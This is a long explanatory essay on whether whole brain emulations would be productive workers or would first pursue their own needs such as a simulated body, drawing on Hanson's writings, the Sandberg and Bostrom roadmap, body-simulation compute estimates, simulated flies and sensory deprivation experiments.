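# Would emulated minds solve their own problems, such as simulating a body, before doing productive work?

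## What is an emulated mind, and why might it not do its work?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a person's mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model, which should then remember, decide and behave much as that person would. The running model is called an emulation, and the person whose brain was scanned is its donor. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and many people think nobody will, so any claim about how an emulation would behave is conditional on someone succeeding. *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* lists objections including the brain's complexity, philosophical doubts about treating a mind as a set of functions, and doubts about the engineering.

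Economists and futurists who take the idea seriously have mostly assumed that emulations would work, and work hard. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this at the greatest length. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, starts from the possibility of training an emulation to do a job and then copying it a million times. Some years earlier, a commenter on Hanson's blog had worried that a human mind without a human body would be wretched, and that if it did any work at all, it would work on getting itself a body.

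### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop, divides the task of emulating a brain into scanning, interpretation and simulation. For the scan, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into pieces and image each one. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Software would then trace the nerve cells through the images, find the synapses, where one cell signals to another, and estimate how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would store the current state of every small unit and repeatedly update it, using a rule for how that state changes with signals from other units.

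Emulating a brain would not require anyone to understand how the whole brain produces a thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to porting a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, so long as they understand the language it is written in. ("Upload" is an older word for an emulation.) The plan does depend on an unproven assumption that details below some level don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, emulation is infeasible.

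People who can copy a mind without understanding it would not know which part to edit if they disliked one of its desires. So the first generation of emulations, made from few donors before anyone can select widely among them or alter them much, would have their donors' desires more or less intact.

The roadmap also sets out levels of success. One is an emulation that keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular brain and responds as that brain would. Another is an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of an ordinary human job. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how far achieving the first would help achieve the second. The commenter's worry is that an emulation might achieve the first but not the second, and be useless as an employee *because* it is a faithful copy of someone who would hate the circumstances. This worry doesn't depend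 on whether the emulation would feel anything. As Hanson pointed out, the model must at least act as if it feels, because it acts like the original brain, and a model that behaves like a despairing person leaves the work undone.

### The body and the world around it

A brain model alone has nowhere to send its motor signals and no sensory input. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore describe a system with three parts: the brain model, a body simulation and an environment simulation. If the emulation decides to pick up a cup, the brain model sends out the signals that would have gone down the donor's nerves, and the body simulation turns them into an arm movement. The environment simulation calculates when the fingers meet the cup, and the body simulation turns that contact into touch signals for the brain model. The body simulation would also have to simulate some of the body's chemistry, such as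 glucose and hormones, because these affect the brain.

The environment simulation is the most convenient place to connect the brain model to the outside world. A client's contract could appear as a document on a virtual desk. Alternatively, the makers could connect the brain model to a robot body, and the computer running it would not have to be inside the robot.

The roadmap allows that an entry-level emulation could do without some of the senses and without a fully natural bodily experience, but it adds that embodiment and communication become important over the long term, especially for human minds. A simulation is adequate if it is good enough for the emulation to function and act, and convincing if it is hard or impossible to tell from the real thing. An emulation with an adequate body could type and read and still miss the taste of food or the feel of another person's skin.

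An emulation would differ from any human worker, even one with the same mind, because it could be copied and could be restarted from an earlier state. If the makers can read out the state of a brain model, they can write it into a second computer while the first keeps running. The two minds would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. All the emulations descended from one donor's scan form a copy family. The makers could also store a snapshot of an emulation, called a saved state, and restart the emulation from it later. Hanson thought of saved states mainly as backups against accidents, but an employer could also use them to return a worker to how it was before it became discouraged.

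The other difference is speed. A faster computer could run the same mind faster, so that it lived through weeks while a day passed outside. Hanson's 1994 essay describes an emulation running about 260 times faster than a person, in a body seven millimetres tall so that its limbs could keep up with its mind. But Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a living brain if computing power is the bottleneck, which would make it hard for them to deal with the physical world in real time.

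### Where the question arose

The exchange took place under Hanson's post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, which probably dates from late 2010, since a reader's comment there describes Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, published that October, as new. Citing Russian serfdom as a precedent, Hanson argued that if an emulation costs $10 a year to run and can earn $100, the gap will tempt people to run stolen copies as slaves. He argued that the more reliable protection is to let pay fall close to a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of running the emulation.

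A commenter addressed by another reader as "dirk" thought that this skipped a step. Dirk argued that the first emulations would be deeply depressed at having a human mind but no human body, and would get nothing done. They might spend their time on pornography, and with no hope of attracting a partner, they would have no reason to work. Any work they did do would be on their own problems, such as how to simulate a human body. According to a later comment, they would build robot bodies with human-like sensations before anything else.

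That later comment also makes the best point in the exchange, which is that the first emulations would exist before the selection that produces Hanson's hard-working population. They would be scans of ordinary people with, in the commenter's phrase, "all too human desires". The commenter also asserts that an army of quadriplegics would be very hard to motivate, a claim about real people that evidence can test. Another comment in the thread compared a newly made emulation to a person in a sensory deprivation tank and asked how anyone would get useful work out of a mind that spent much of its time hallucinating.

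Most of the complaint was about sex, so most of the other readers' answers were too. One supposed that first-generation emulations would prefer to live in virtual reality and have sex with each other there, but thought it more likely that the more competitive ones would find ways to switch off their sex drive to save processor time. Another pointed out that some people are happily asexual. If employers copy a handful of ideal donors millions of times, as laboratories have done with Henrietta Lacks's cancer cells since 1951, a trait that nearly everyone has is no obstacle, because employers can choose donors who lack it. The same reader noted that doctors can already suppress sex drive with hormones.

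These replies are only partly convincing. An asexual donor has still eaten, slept, stretched and walked about for decades, and could miss these things. The virtual reality answer assumes that somebody has already built the virtual bodies, but dirk expected the emulations to be busy doing that themselves. Hormones could calm an emulation only if its makers had modelled how hormones act on the brain. Makers who did this well could presumably set the level as they liked, but Hanson expected brain models that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong to go mad or attempt suicide.

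### The objection, step by step

With the sex and the jokes removed, the argument needs five premises:

1. The emulation has no body, or a much poorer one than the donor had.
2. It keeps the donor's human desires.
3. Wanting what a body gives, and not having it, disables the emulation or takes up its attention.
4. Nobody else supplies the remedy.
5. Employers cannot get round the problem by choosing other donors or copies, or by paying.

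If all five hold, the emulation does not do its assigned work, meaning the tasks that its creators, employers or customers want from it. At best, it does that work after finishing its own project, meaning whatever effort it directs at its own condition or aims. If any of the five fails, this conclusion no longer follows.

The claim that the emulation keeps human desires is almost true by definition, at least for the first generation. The claim that it has no body is weak as dirk stated it, because the roadmap's design includes a simulated or robotic body from the start, and an emulation built without one would be incomplete. This doesn't rule out a milder version of the claim, in which the emulation has a body that is adequate but far from convincing.

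This weakens, but does not refute, the claim that nobody else supplies the remedy. Anyone who wants to sell an emulation's labour has a commercial reason to give it a body good enough to work with. They have much less reason to pay for a convincing meal or a convincing embrace, unless the lack of it affects the work. So if emulations do take up a project of their own, it will most likely be closing the gap between the body their makers considered sufficient and the body they remember. The thread contains only guesses about whether that lack would disable or preoccupy them, which is a factual question about human minds. Whether employers could overcome the problem through selection or spending is a question for economics.

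### Cannot, will not, or not yet

The thread also conflates three different problems. An emulation might be unable to work because it hallucinates or has lost its reason. It might be able to work but refuse, or sit idle, because it sees no point. Or it might work well, but on its own project first. These look the same to an employer after the first week, but they have different causes and remedies, and they are hard to combine. Writing software that feeds a brain believable sensations is demanding technical work. A mind too disturbed to review a contract could not do it, and a mind too depressed to care about anything would not start. An emulation that can build itself a body therefore has its faculties in order, and whether it does its assigned work depends on what it wants and what terms it can get.

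The economist Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, defends the bleakest of the three outcomes. *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* argues that human minds evolved for hunter-gatherer life and already suffer in modern industrial conditions, with depression as the main evidence. Going from an office to a disembodied existence would be a far larger change than the move to industrial life. Dourado allows that engineers could simulate a suitable diet, or the signals a brain gets from sunlight and exercise, but expects that for every factor they controlled, they would miss perhaps thousands that nobody had thought of. He therefore expects the emulation to go insane quickly and provide no cheap labour.

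On this account, the emulation fails before it can start a project of its own. The argument depends heavily on those thousands of unknown factors, and Dourado gives no reason to think that many of them are individually serious. The comparison with modern life also supports both sides, since most people in industrial countries live very unlike hunter-gatherers and still go to work. Makers who saw an emulation break down could also restart it many times from an earlier saved state, with something changed each time. Dourado doubts that later attempts would go much better, and also doubts that anyone would allow them, given what each failure would mean for the emulated mind. The second doubt seems stronger to me.

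Hanson granted part of this in 1994, writing that an upload without some connection to the world would likely "go crazy or attempt suicide". But he thought that even with very crude fingers, and crude eyes or ears, uploads might find life worth living and earn a living in trades that need little contact with the physical world, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Better robot bodies or virtual reality would later open most other trades to them, and they would then miss their original bodies much less. This is also conjecture, and Hanson cites no studies of people with reduced senses to support it. But it describes a middle case that both the commenter and Dourado overlook, in which an emulation with crude senses could be sane and productive and still miss its old body a good deal. Such an emulation would be the most likely to have both the ability and the motive to put its own project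 first.

All these scenarios assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, as the title of Hanson's 1994 essay suggests. One reader in the thread disagreed, expecting engineers to use parts of the brain's design long before anyone could copy a whole person. In late 2026 the assumption looks weak, because AI systems now prove long-open mathematical conjectures and finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, while the emulation of a human brain remains a plan. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if AI came first, it would remove some of the economic reasons for emulation without ruling it out, and might speed up the neuroscience behind it. AI might then also have built a good simulated body before the first emulation needed one.

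## How much of a body would an emulated mind need, and can one be simulated?

The first premise of dirk's objection is that an emulation would have no body, or a much poorer one than its donor had. An emulation with no limbs, sight or sound is unlikely, because simulating these takes little computing compared with simulating a brain, and the makers of games and medical software have their own reasons to do it. A much poorer body is plausible, but the shortfall would mostly be internal: hunger, hormones, and the feeling that a limb went where its owner meant it to go. Simulating these requires knowing how a brain and a body affect each other, and that knowledge is much scarcer than computing power.

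### Adequate and convincing simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom apply "adequate" and "convincing" separately to the body and to its environment. An adequate environment must stimulate the brain model and respond to it well enough for researchers to check how the emulation is performing. In 2008, they thought that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life might already meet this low standard for testing and development, although these offered little beyond sight and sound.

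A simulation has to convince the emulation as well as the researchers, but it can be inaccurate in places because people overlook large errors. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which people accepted a 20% change in an object's length when they weren't paying direct attention to it, and a 3% change when they were. As a demanding test of a simulated body for laboratory animals, they suggest connecting a real animal to it and seeing whether the animal notices.

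They thought a person might adapt to merely adequate surroundings, but would probably find them confining or short of stimulation. Convincing surroundings might therefore be necessary only for an emulation's long-term mental well-being. Makers could overlook the problem if they tested the surroundings for only hours or days, since the emulation would have to live in them for years.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over whether an emulated mind could use any workable body or would need a copy of the donor's. The argument for a copy is that practice tunes a person's movements to the length and weight of their limbs and the properties of their muscles, partly through changes in the spinal cord, so a donor's skills might not survive a move to different limbs. Hormones and other body chemicals also shape temperament and drives.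 The argument against needing a copy is that people lose limbs and organs, or come to rely on artificial replacements for parts of the ear or eye, without losing their memories or character.

That dispute is mostly about whether the emulation would still be the same person. For the question of work, the second argument seems good enough, provided that the brain model can still learn. The emulation would then need some practice to use a workable body that isn't the donor's, and how much matters a good deal, as the spinal cord case below shows.

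### What the body has to supply

Muscles and joints are the best-developed part of body simulation. By 2008, researchers had a model of human walking driven by 54 muscles. Another model of the body, with about 200 rigid bones and more than 300 independent directions of movement, ran on an ordinary workstation. But the walking model was controlled by a program that searched for the gait that used the least energy, not by a simulated nervous system. Getting a particular person's emulated brain to make the skeleton walk would be harder.

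Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, comes from receptors that register how far muscles and tendons have stretched. A body simulation calculates this stretch anyway to move the limbs, so it only has to convert the result into nerve signals. Balance is even easier to simulate. It depends on gravity and the movement of fluid in the inner ear, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered the computation minuscule.

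Touch is harder to simulate. The software has to detect where the body meets an object, calculate the force on the skin and perhaps how the skin deforms, and reproduce the vibration when a finger slides across a surface. Realistic touch may need a thousand or more updates a second, compared with about thirty for vision. Soft objects are harder still because they give and spring back. Temperature is simple if every virtual object has one, and too much force or heat could trigger pain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that simulating the pain of inflammation might be needless realism.

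For smell, the software would have to model how molecules travel through the air to the nose. A fairly simple model of the airflow would probably be enough, because the human sense of smell is slow and spatially coarse. But someone would have to decide which molecules to include, and humans have about 350 working genes for smell receptors. Taste involves only a handful of receptor types, but eating combines taste, smell and texture, so a plausible meal might require an especially detailed physical model of what is in the mouth.

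As of 2008, nobody had worked on simulated smell and taste for virtual reality, mainly because no device existed to deliver them to a living user. An emulation wouldn't need one, because the software could send signals straight to the model's nerves. But without such devices, no industry had a reason to build a stock of simulated smells and flavours, as the games industry has done with images and sounds, so an emulation's makers might have to start almost from nothing.

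### The cost of computing it

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. One teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations a second.

Sandberg and Bostrom based their estimate for the body on a detailed simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb, which took 240 seconds per frame on a single processor running at a few billion operations a second. The whole body has about 600 muscles, 20 times as many, and they concluded that simulating a complete body would take on the order of 100 TFLOPS. This may be a little low. At 30 frames a second, their inputs give 144 TFLOPS for every billion operations a second the processor performed, so a few billion would mean several hundred TFLOPS.

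They estimated that a convincing environment covering all the senses would take several hundred TFLOPS, most of it for vision. One estimate they cite for photographic realism at 30 images a second ranges from about 520 to 1,040 TFLOPS, but they expected large savings from calculating only what the retina can pick up, with fine detail only at the centre of gaze. Simulating all the sound in a room two metres on each side would take up to 16 TFLOPS.

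A reasonable round figure for the body and environment together is therefore 500 TFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. The computing power the brain requires depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. The table compares the 500 TFLOPS figure with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the brain.

| What the brain model represents | Brain (FLOPS) | Body and environment, relative to the brain |
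|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| Electrical state of many small compartments in each neuron | 10²² | 0.000005% |
| The same, with the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 0.000000005% |

Participants in the 2007 workshop generally agreed that an emulation would need one of the last three levels of detail. At the least demanding of these, simulating a convincing body and world would add only 1/2,000 to the computing power needed for the brain. The body and world would add substantially to the total only at the level in the first row, which averages over groups of neurons. A model at that level would probably lose whatever distinguishes one person's brain from another's, and so would not be an emulation of the donor.

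The 10¹⁸ figure also looks too low by a factor of ten. It comes from 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each, and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. A newer estimate from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, also puts the requirement for a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOPS, with one to three petabytes of memory. Simulating the body and environment would add 0.005% to the 10¹⁹ FLOPS.

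El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s, can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the new estimate corresponds to about six such machines working at full efficiency. In practice they would be less efficient, because memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data now limit large brain simulations more than raw processing does, as Zanichelli and colleagues found. In the human-scale run they describe in most detail, a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and the model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. A mind running at a hundredth of normal speed needs a body and a world that run equally slowly, so slowing the brain doesn't increase the body's share of the computation.

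Simulations have grown since then, but they still leave out the body. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a supercomputer in Shenzhen, sustaining 24 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Simulating the body and environment would have added about 2% to that, even if the model had run as fast as a living brain. Brain scans determined roughly how many neurons each region should have and how strongly regions should connect, but the software drew the individual connections from statistical distributions, so the model is not a copy of anyone. The connections never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

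### Cheap luxury and expensive inspection

Hanson has long argued that emulations could live in luxurious virtual surroundings, because even very detailed virtual reality would take little computing compared with running the brain. He told one group of readers that a dirty hut takes as much computing to simulate as a mansion, so even poor emulations could have comfortable surroundings. He also said that emulations might spend an extra 0.1% of the brain's computing cost on virtual reality if that raised their productivity by more than 0.1%. By the estimates above, 0.1% would more than cover a convincing body and environment.

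One reader objected that detail would become the luxury, and that poor emulations would live in mansions that unpleasantly didn't look, sound or smell quite right. Hanson concedes something similar in *The Age of Em*. He writes that simulating surroundings an emulation couldn't tell from the real thing, even on careful examination, might in many familiar settings cost many times as much as simulating its brain.

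This seems to conflict with Sandberg and Bostrom's few hundred TFLOPS, which they also meant for an environment that is hard or impossible to tell from reality. Hanson probably had a harder test in mind. Simulating a wooden desk that looks right, feels hard and makes the right sound when someone knocks on it takes little computation. But if the emulation saws the desk in half, puts a splinter under a microscope and leaves the rest out in the rain for a year, the software has to work out what real wood would do, and there is no obvious limit to how much computation that could take. Sandberg and Bostrom asked only for plausibility, which they considered more important than accuracy.

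A virtual office probably only has to be plausible, since a worker who knows the desk is virtual has little reason to mind that it fails under a microscope. The body is harder to simulate convincingly, because people inspect their own bodies closely without meaning to. A person's tongue, for example, has been exploring the same teeth for decades. An emulation could not avoid noticing its mouth, its breathing or the weight of its arms as easily as it could avoid examining the furniture. So if anything seemed wrong, it would most likely be the body, and cheap computing would help fix it only if someone knew what to simulate.

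### Eon's embodied fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company joined an existing model of a fruit fly's brain to an existing model of its body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, based on the wiring diagram of a real adult fly. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its input and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body model has 87 independent joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a fly.

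The simulated brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar, for example, activates the neurons that respond to sugar in a real fly. The brain model calculates its response, and the software reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats. In Eon's demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom itself when virtual dust builds up on it, and then continues to the food and eats.

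Eon Systems acknowledged that this is less than it appears. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the model uses only a few of them, such as two for steering and one for forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs rather than the brain model. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The fly's visual system is connected but so far has little influence on what the fly does.

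Eon's simulated fly eats without ever being hungry, because the model leaves out most of a fly's internal state. Real flies respond differently to the same sugar depending on whether they have eaten, and their arousal, hormones and recent experience matter too. The model also largely lacks learning.

Even the timing would be a problem for a human. One exchange every 15 milliseconds is about 67 a second, which Eon warned may be too slow for some fly behaviours, and realistic human touch may need a thousand or more. More computing power would fix the timing, but it would not show how strongly a given neuron should bend a given joint, or how strongly a touch on the skin should excite a given nerve. Eon suggested that more recordings from real flies might help, but people are much harder to record from. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be feasible to record most of the neurons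 in a human brain individually.

The trained controllers are promising for an employer, though. If a human emulation could convey which way it wanted to walk, similar controllers could handle the steps. Its makers could give it a body that moved well, long before anyone understood how a real brain moves a real body.

### The digital sphinx

Also in 2026, a group of neuroscientists showed how misleading a body that moves well can be. They built a deliberately absurd animal, a "digital sphinx" with the brain of the worm *C. elegans* and the body of a fly. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, and it moves by wriggling.

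The team took the signals from 148 sensors that reported the positions and movements of the fly's legs and body, and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The training rewarded the network for matching recordings of real flies. The sphinx learned to walk very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

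We learn nothing about worms or flies from the result, because a flexible enough interface can produce good walking from almost anything connected to it. The researchers pointed out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning took place in the artificial network between the brain and the legs.

This is a problem for judging a virtual animal by its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal for an "embodied Turing test", which an emulated animal passes if it moves about, learns and responds to threats as the real animal would, even if mismatches remain inside it. The sphinx would fail the full test because it could only walk, but it passed one conspicuous part of it with the wrong brain.

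The same trick in a human emulation could satisfy the employer but leave the emulation badly off. The employer sees the effects of the outgoing signals, such as hands typing and legs walking, but only the emulation receives the signals coming back. If its makers connected those as carelessly as the sphinx's, a bent knee might feel like a burning ear, or like nothing, while the legs walked perfectly. Nobody would deliberately connect a human interface at random, but small errors of this kind could go undetected in tests that only checked movement.

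A human emulation has a great advantage over an emulated fly because it could say what was wrong with its simulated body. Its makers could touch each virtual finger in turn and ask which one it felt. They could check skin and joints this way fairly quickly, because people can say where they feel a touch. Internal sensations would take longer, since few people could explain how their stomach felt wrong.

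### The spinal cord and relearning to move

An emulation made from a scan of only the brain would lack some of what its donor had learned about moving. Sandberg and Bostrom point to evidence that the spinal cord does more than relay signals and produce reflexes. Its neurons can learn, and its networks for standing and stepping are very flexible.

The makers could attach a standard spinal cord, scanned once and used for everyone, and let the brain and cord adapt to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might take as long as rehabilitation after an injury, or months of the emulation's own time, and that the simulated body would be essentially paralysed until then. They called this a major limitation on the emulation's usefulness, but they didn't regard it as a threat to personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were. They raised similar concerns about the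 retina and the clusters of nerve cells outside the brain that help run the internal organs.

How long an employer would wait for an emulation to relearn how to walk depends heavily on the emulation's speed. Three months of practice would take between 16 and 30 years of outside time at the speeds of the human-scale run on graphics chips, but nine days at ten times the speed of a living brain. Current models like that of Feng and colleagues could never relearn it, because their connections don't change. But an emulation that couldn't form new memories would be a poor employee even if it didn't need to walk, so any emulation worth hiring would be able to relearn.

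The simplest of several ways to shorten or avoid the paralysis is to scan the donor's spinal cord along with the brain. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 10,000 in the brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom considered the extra work negligible. The makers would be unable to do this only if they thought of it too late or had to start from a brain preserved without its cord.

An emulation that was paralysed below the neck might still look around and speak (with software handling its breathing), because the nerves that move the eyes, face and tongue come mainly from the brain and brainstem, which a brain scan should include. It might also be able to type. Zanichelli and colleagues describe three people with quadriplegia who control a computer cursor through a brain implant made by the company Neuralink, and who were recently using it for an average of six and a half hours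 a day. That implant has 1,024 electrodes, whereas the makers of an emulation could read the activity of every neuron in the model, without surgery or electrodes that slip out of place.

Finally, once one emulation of a donor had learned to use the standard body, its makers could save its state and start every later copy of that donor from there. Only the first emulation from each donor would have to endure the months of paralysis, though later copies would remember them.

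### Hormones, nutrients and hunger

A body also surrounds the brain with chemicals, including nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. People notice few of these directly, but they feel hunger or thirst after the chemicals act on the hypothalamus, a part of the brain.

Keeping track of the body's chemicals looks manageable. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, human metabolism involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, while a brain model has to be updated at least a thousand times a second. By 2008, simple models could already reproduce blood oxygen levels, which might be enough to make an emulation feel the effects of running upstairs. Sandberg and Bostrom thought similarly simple models of nutrients and hormones could produce a realistic response to hunger and eating. The task would be much larger if proteins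 had to be modelled too, since by one estimate there are about 650,000 interactions between human proteins.

The brain's response is the difficult part. Neuromodulators are substances that change how neurons behave over a wider area or a longer time than an ordinary signal between two cells. In 2008, scientists knew of more than 200, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably need to include all their interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that most brain models still left neuromodulation out, and that measuring these substances across a brain was even harder than recording its electrical activity.

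A brain model without working neuromodulation would have no normal moods and might not learn, so it would fail as an emulation before it could be put to work. If its makers got the brain's chemistry right, supplying the body's would mostly mean setting a few thousand chemical levels to sensible values. Any errors left in a working emulation would therefore tend to be subtle. For example, it might never feel quite rested, or its appetite might not respond to what it had eaten.

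The simplest way to supply body chemistry would be to hold it constant at the levels of someone who has slept well and eaten recently. Such an emulation might rarely feel hungry, but it would also never have the satisfaction of a meal after a long day. Some bodily desires depend on signals from the body, and removing those signals could weaken the desires too, whereas dirk's argument assumes that the emulation loses its body but keeps all its bodily desires. An emulation that isn't hungry has less reason to resent the lack of a good dinner. It could still want a meal for its taste, for the company or out of habit, and the wish for another person's touch doesn't depend on blood sugar.

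### What would exist before the first human emulation

The parts of a simulated body most likely to be ready are those that other fields also want. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that games, virtual reality and medical simulation pay for themselves without support from anyone interested in emulation. Doctors could use virtual bodies to practise operations or to test treatments on a model of a particular patient. Robotics researchers have produced fast physics engines, including the one that Eon used for its fly, and Zanichelli and colleagues also point to free software that models human muscles and bones in detail. So a moving skeleton, sight, hearing, balance, the sense of limb position and at least a basic sense of touch would probably all exist before anyone ran a human emulation, and the first emulation would lack them only because of haste or neglect.

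Simulated smell, taste and internal sensation have fewer uses outside brain emulation. A trainee surgeon needs a virtual stomach that looks and cuts like a real one, but doesn't need to feel the sensations it would produce. Research on artificial limbs may help with the connection between body and brain, because it requires recordings from real nerves, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using such recordings to check a simulated body. Beyond that, the people with the strongest reason to simulate these sensations accurately would be those already responsible for an emulation.

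Internal sensation and the fine adjustment of hormones would probably still be unfinished when the first human emulation started, because only the emulation could report whether they felt right, whoever did the programming. It would also have to relearn how to move, unless its makers had scanned the spinal cord. In the meantime, it could probably read a contract and dictate a reply.

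## Can people work when cut off from sensation or movement?

An emulation might be able to read a contract but not think clearly enough to understand it. Readers of Hanson's blog compared emulations to people in sensory deprivation tanks and to quadriplegics, but neither comparison gives much support to the idea that an emulation with a poor body would be unable to work. Volunteers shut away from light and sound became bored, restless and worse at some kinds of thinking, but their thinking suffered mostly because they had nothing to look at or listen to. Paralysed people do work, and many of the things that prevent them from working wouldn't affect an emulation.

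### Paid to do nothing

In 1951, the psychologist Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University began paying students to lie on a bed and do nothing. According to Zubek's *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972), the researchers wanted to understand brainwashing and why people who watch radar screens for hours stop paying attention. The volunteers wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips. They heard little except a fan.

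Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954. In *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), Doane reviewed the 29 volunteers in these early experiments. Eighteen had hallucinations that began at a known time, after 9 to 85 hours (33 on average). Four were confident they had none, and the other seven either couldn't tell whether they had been awake or didn't know when the visions began. In Doane's own experiment, which offered $20 a day for a stay of three to six days, 9 of the 13 volunteers hallucinated.

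They mostly saw simple images, such as patches of light or rows of small patterns like wallpaper. These usually first appeared when their eyes were closed. Some later saw landscapes or groups of people. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one student's vision was of enormous dentures drifting downstream on a raft.

The volunteers also complained that they couldn't concentrate or think clearly. They did badly on anagrams, number problems and tests of verbal fluency, though they could still repeat strings of digits and learn associations as well as before. Some still couldn't study hours after they came out. On this evidence alone, the reader who raised the deprivation tank would have a good case.

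### What later laboratories found

Later experiments did not reproduce the strangest of the McGill results. When Doane's volunteers took off their goggles, all 13 saw the world distorted. For example, floorboards seemed to rise into a ridge, and objects seemed to swell or shrink as the volunteers approached them. Zubek listed a series of later experiments, some lasting 14 days, in which nobody reported severe distortions of this kind. Zubek suspected that a peculiar combination of procedure, personality and motivation had produced them at McGill, and doubted that anyone would ever identify it.

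The share of people who hallucinated depended heavily on what the experimenters counted. Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in sensory deprivation for three days, and 74% reported seeing something, counting spots and lights. Only 23% saw things they couldn't control, and 2% saw things that seemed real even at first. An employer would have reason to worry about the 2%, and perhaps some of the 23%, but a worker who sees dots when they close their eyes can still read a contract.

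The most useful experiment for judging whether people can work under sensory deprivation is a large one that the US Army paid for. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) put 176 soldiers alone in dark, soundproof cubicles for up to four days, each with a bed, a toilet and a refrigerator stocked with a liquid diet. They chose these men at random from a larger group of volunteers and compared them with others who lived more or less normally nearby. The isolated men reported hallucinations, but men from the comparison group reported equally frequent and vivid ones after only a short time in the dark.

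The soldiers took tests over an intercom after about three days alone. They were worse than the comparison group at thinking of words beginning with a given letter and at counting down from 100 in sevens. They were about as good at mental arithmetic and at working out how to make change with coins, and better at remembering digits. They also did well at the very dull task of releasing a lever whenever they heard a tone, with two to six minutes between tones. On average, they were slow to respond to 1.1 of the first six tones and 2.0 of the last six, compared with 1.7 and 3.1 for men tested in lighted rooms.

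These tests took minutes, far less than a day's work. The soldiers who reported the most trouble concentrating tended to score better on the two tasks that isolation had made harder, perhaps because they put in more effort. Myers and colleagues warned that longer and more complex work might expose serious impairments that a brief effort could hide.

A bigger problem with the scores is that 65 of the 176 men (37%) had asked to leave early, so the later tests left out many of the people who had coped worst. This dropout rate was typical. Zubek reported that about a third of volunteers gave up whether the experiment was meant to last 2, 4, 7 or 14 days. The soldiers mostly blamed boredom and restlessness, though some said that their thoughts had become jumbled or that they found the darkness oppressive. These were healthy young men whom the Army had already screened for psychiatric problems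 and who, unlike an emulation, could go home.

### How much of it was expectation?

In 1964, the psychologists Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe published an experiment on what they called the psychology of the "panic button". They suspected that volunteers in sensory deprivation experiments behaved strangely partly because the experimenters had made it obvious that something strange might happen. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) wrote in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* that Orne and Scheibe could produce "sensory deprivation" effects merely by changing the cues around the volunteer.

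Experimenters continued to provide such cues. Mind Hacks' *hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) describes a study that also gave volunteers a panic button. After 15 minutes of deprivation, they reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood, especially if they were already prone to hallucinate.

Expectation can't explain everything, since neither the experimenters nor the volunteers at McGill had expected hallucinations. Myers and colleagues tested its role by putting 120 other men in the cubicles for half an hour and asking them to predict how four days there would affect someone. The men predicted the general drop in mood quite accurately. But of 23 more specific kinds of experience, such as vivid dreams or a changed sense of one's body, they predicted only five correctly and got eight flatly wrong. So the soldiers who stayed for days were probably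 not just reporting what they thought isolation should feel like, although expectation may have lowered their mood.

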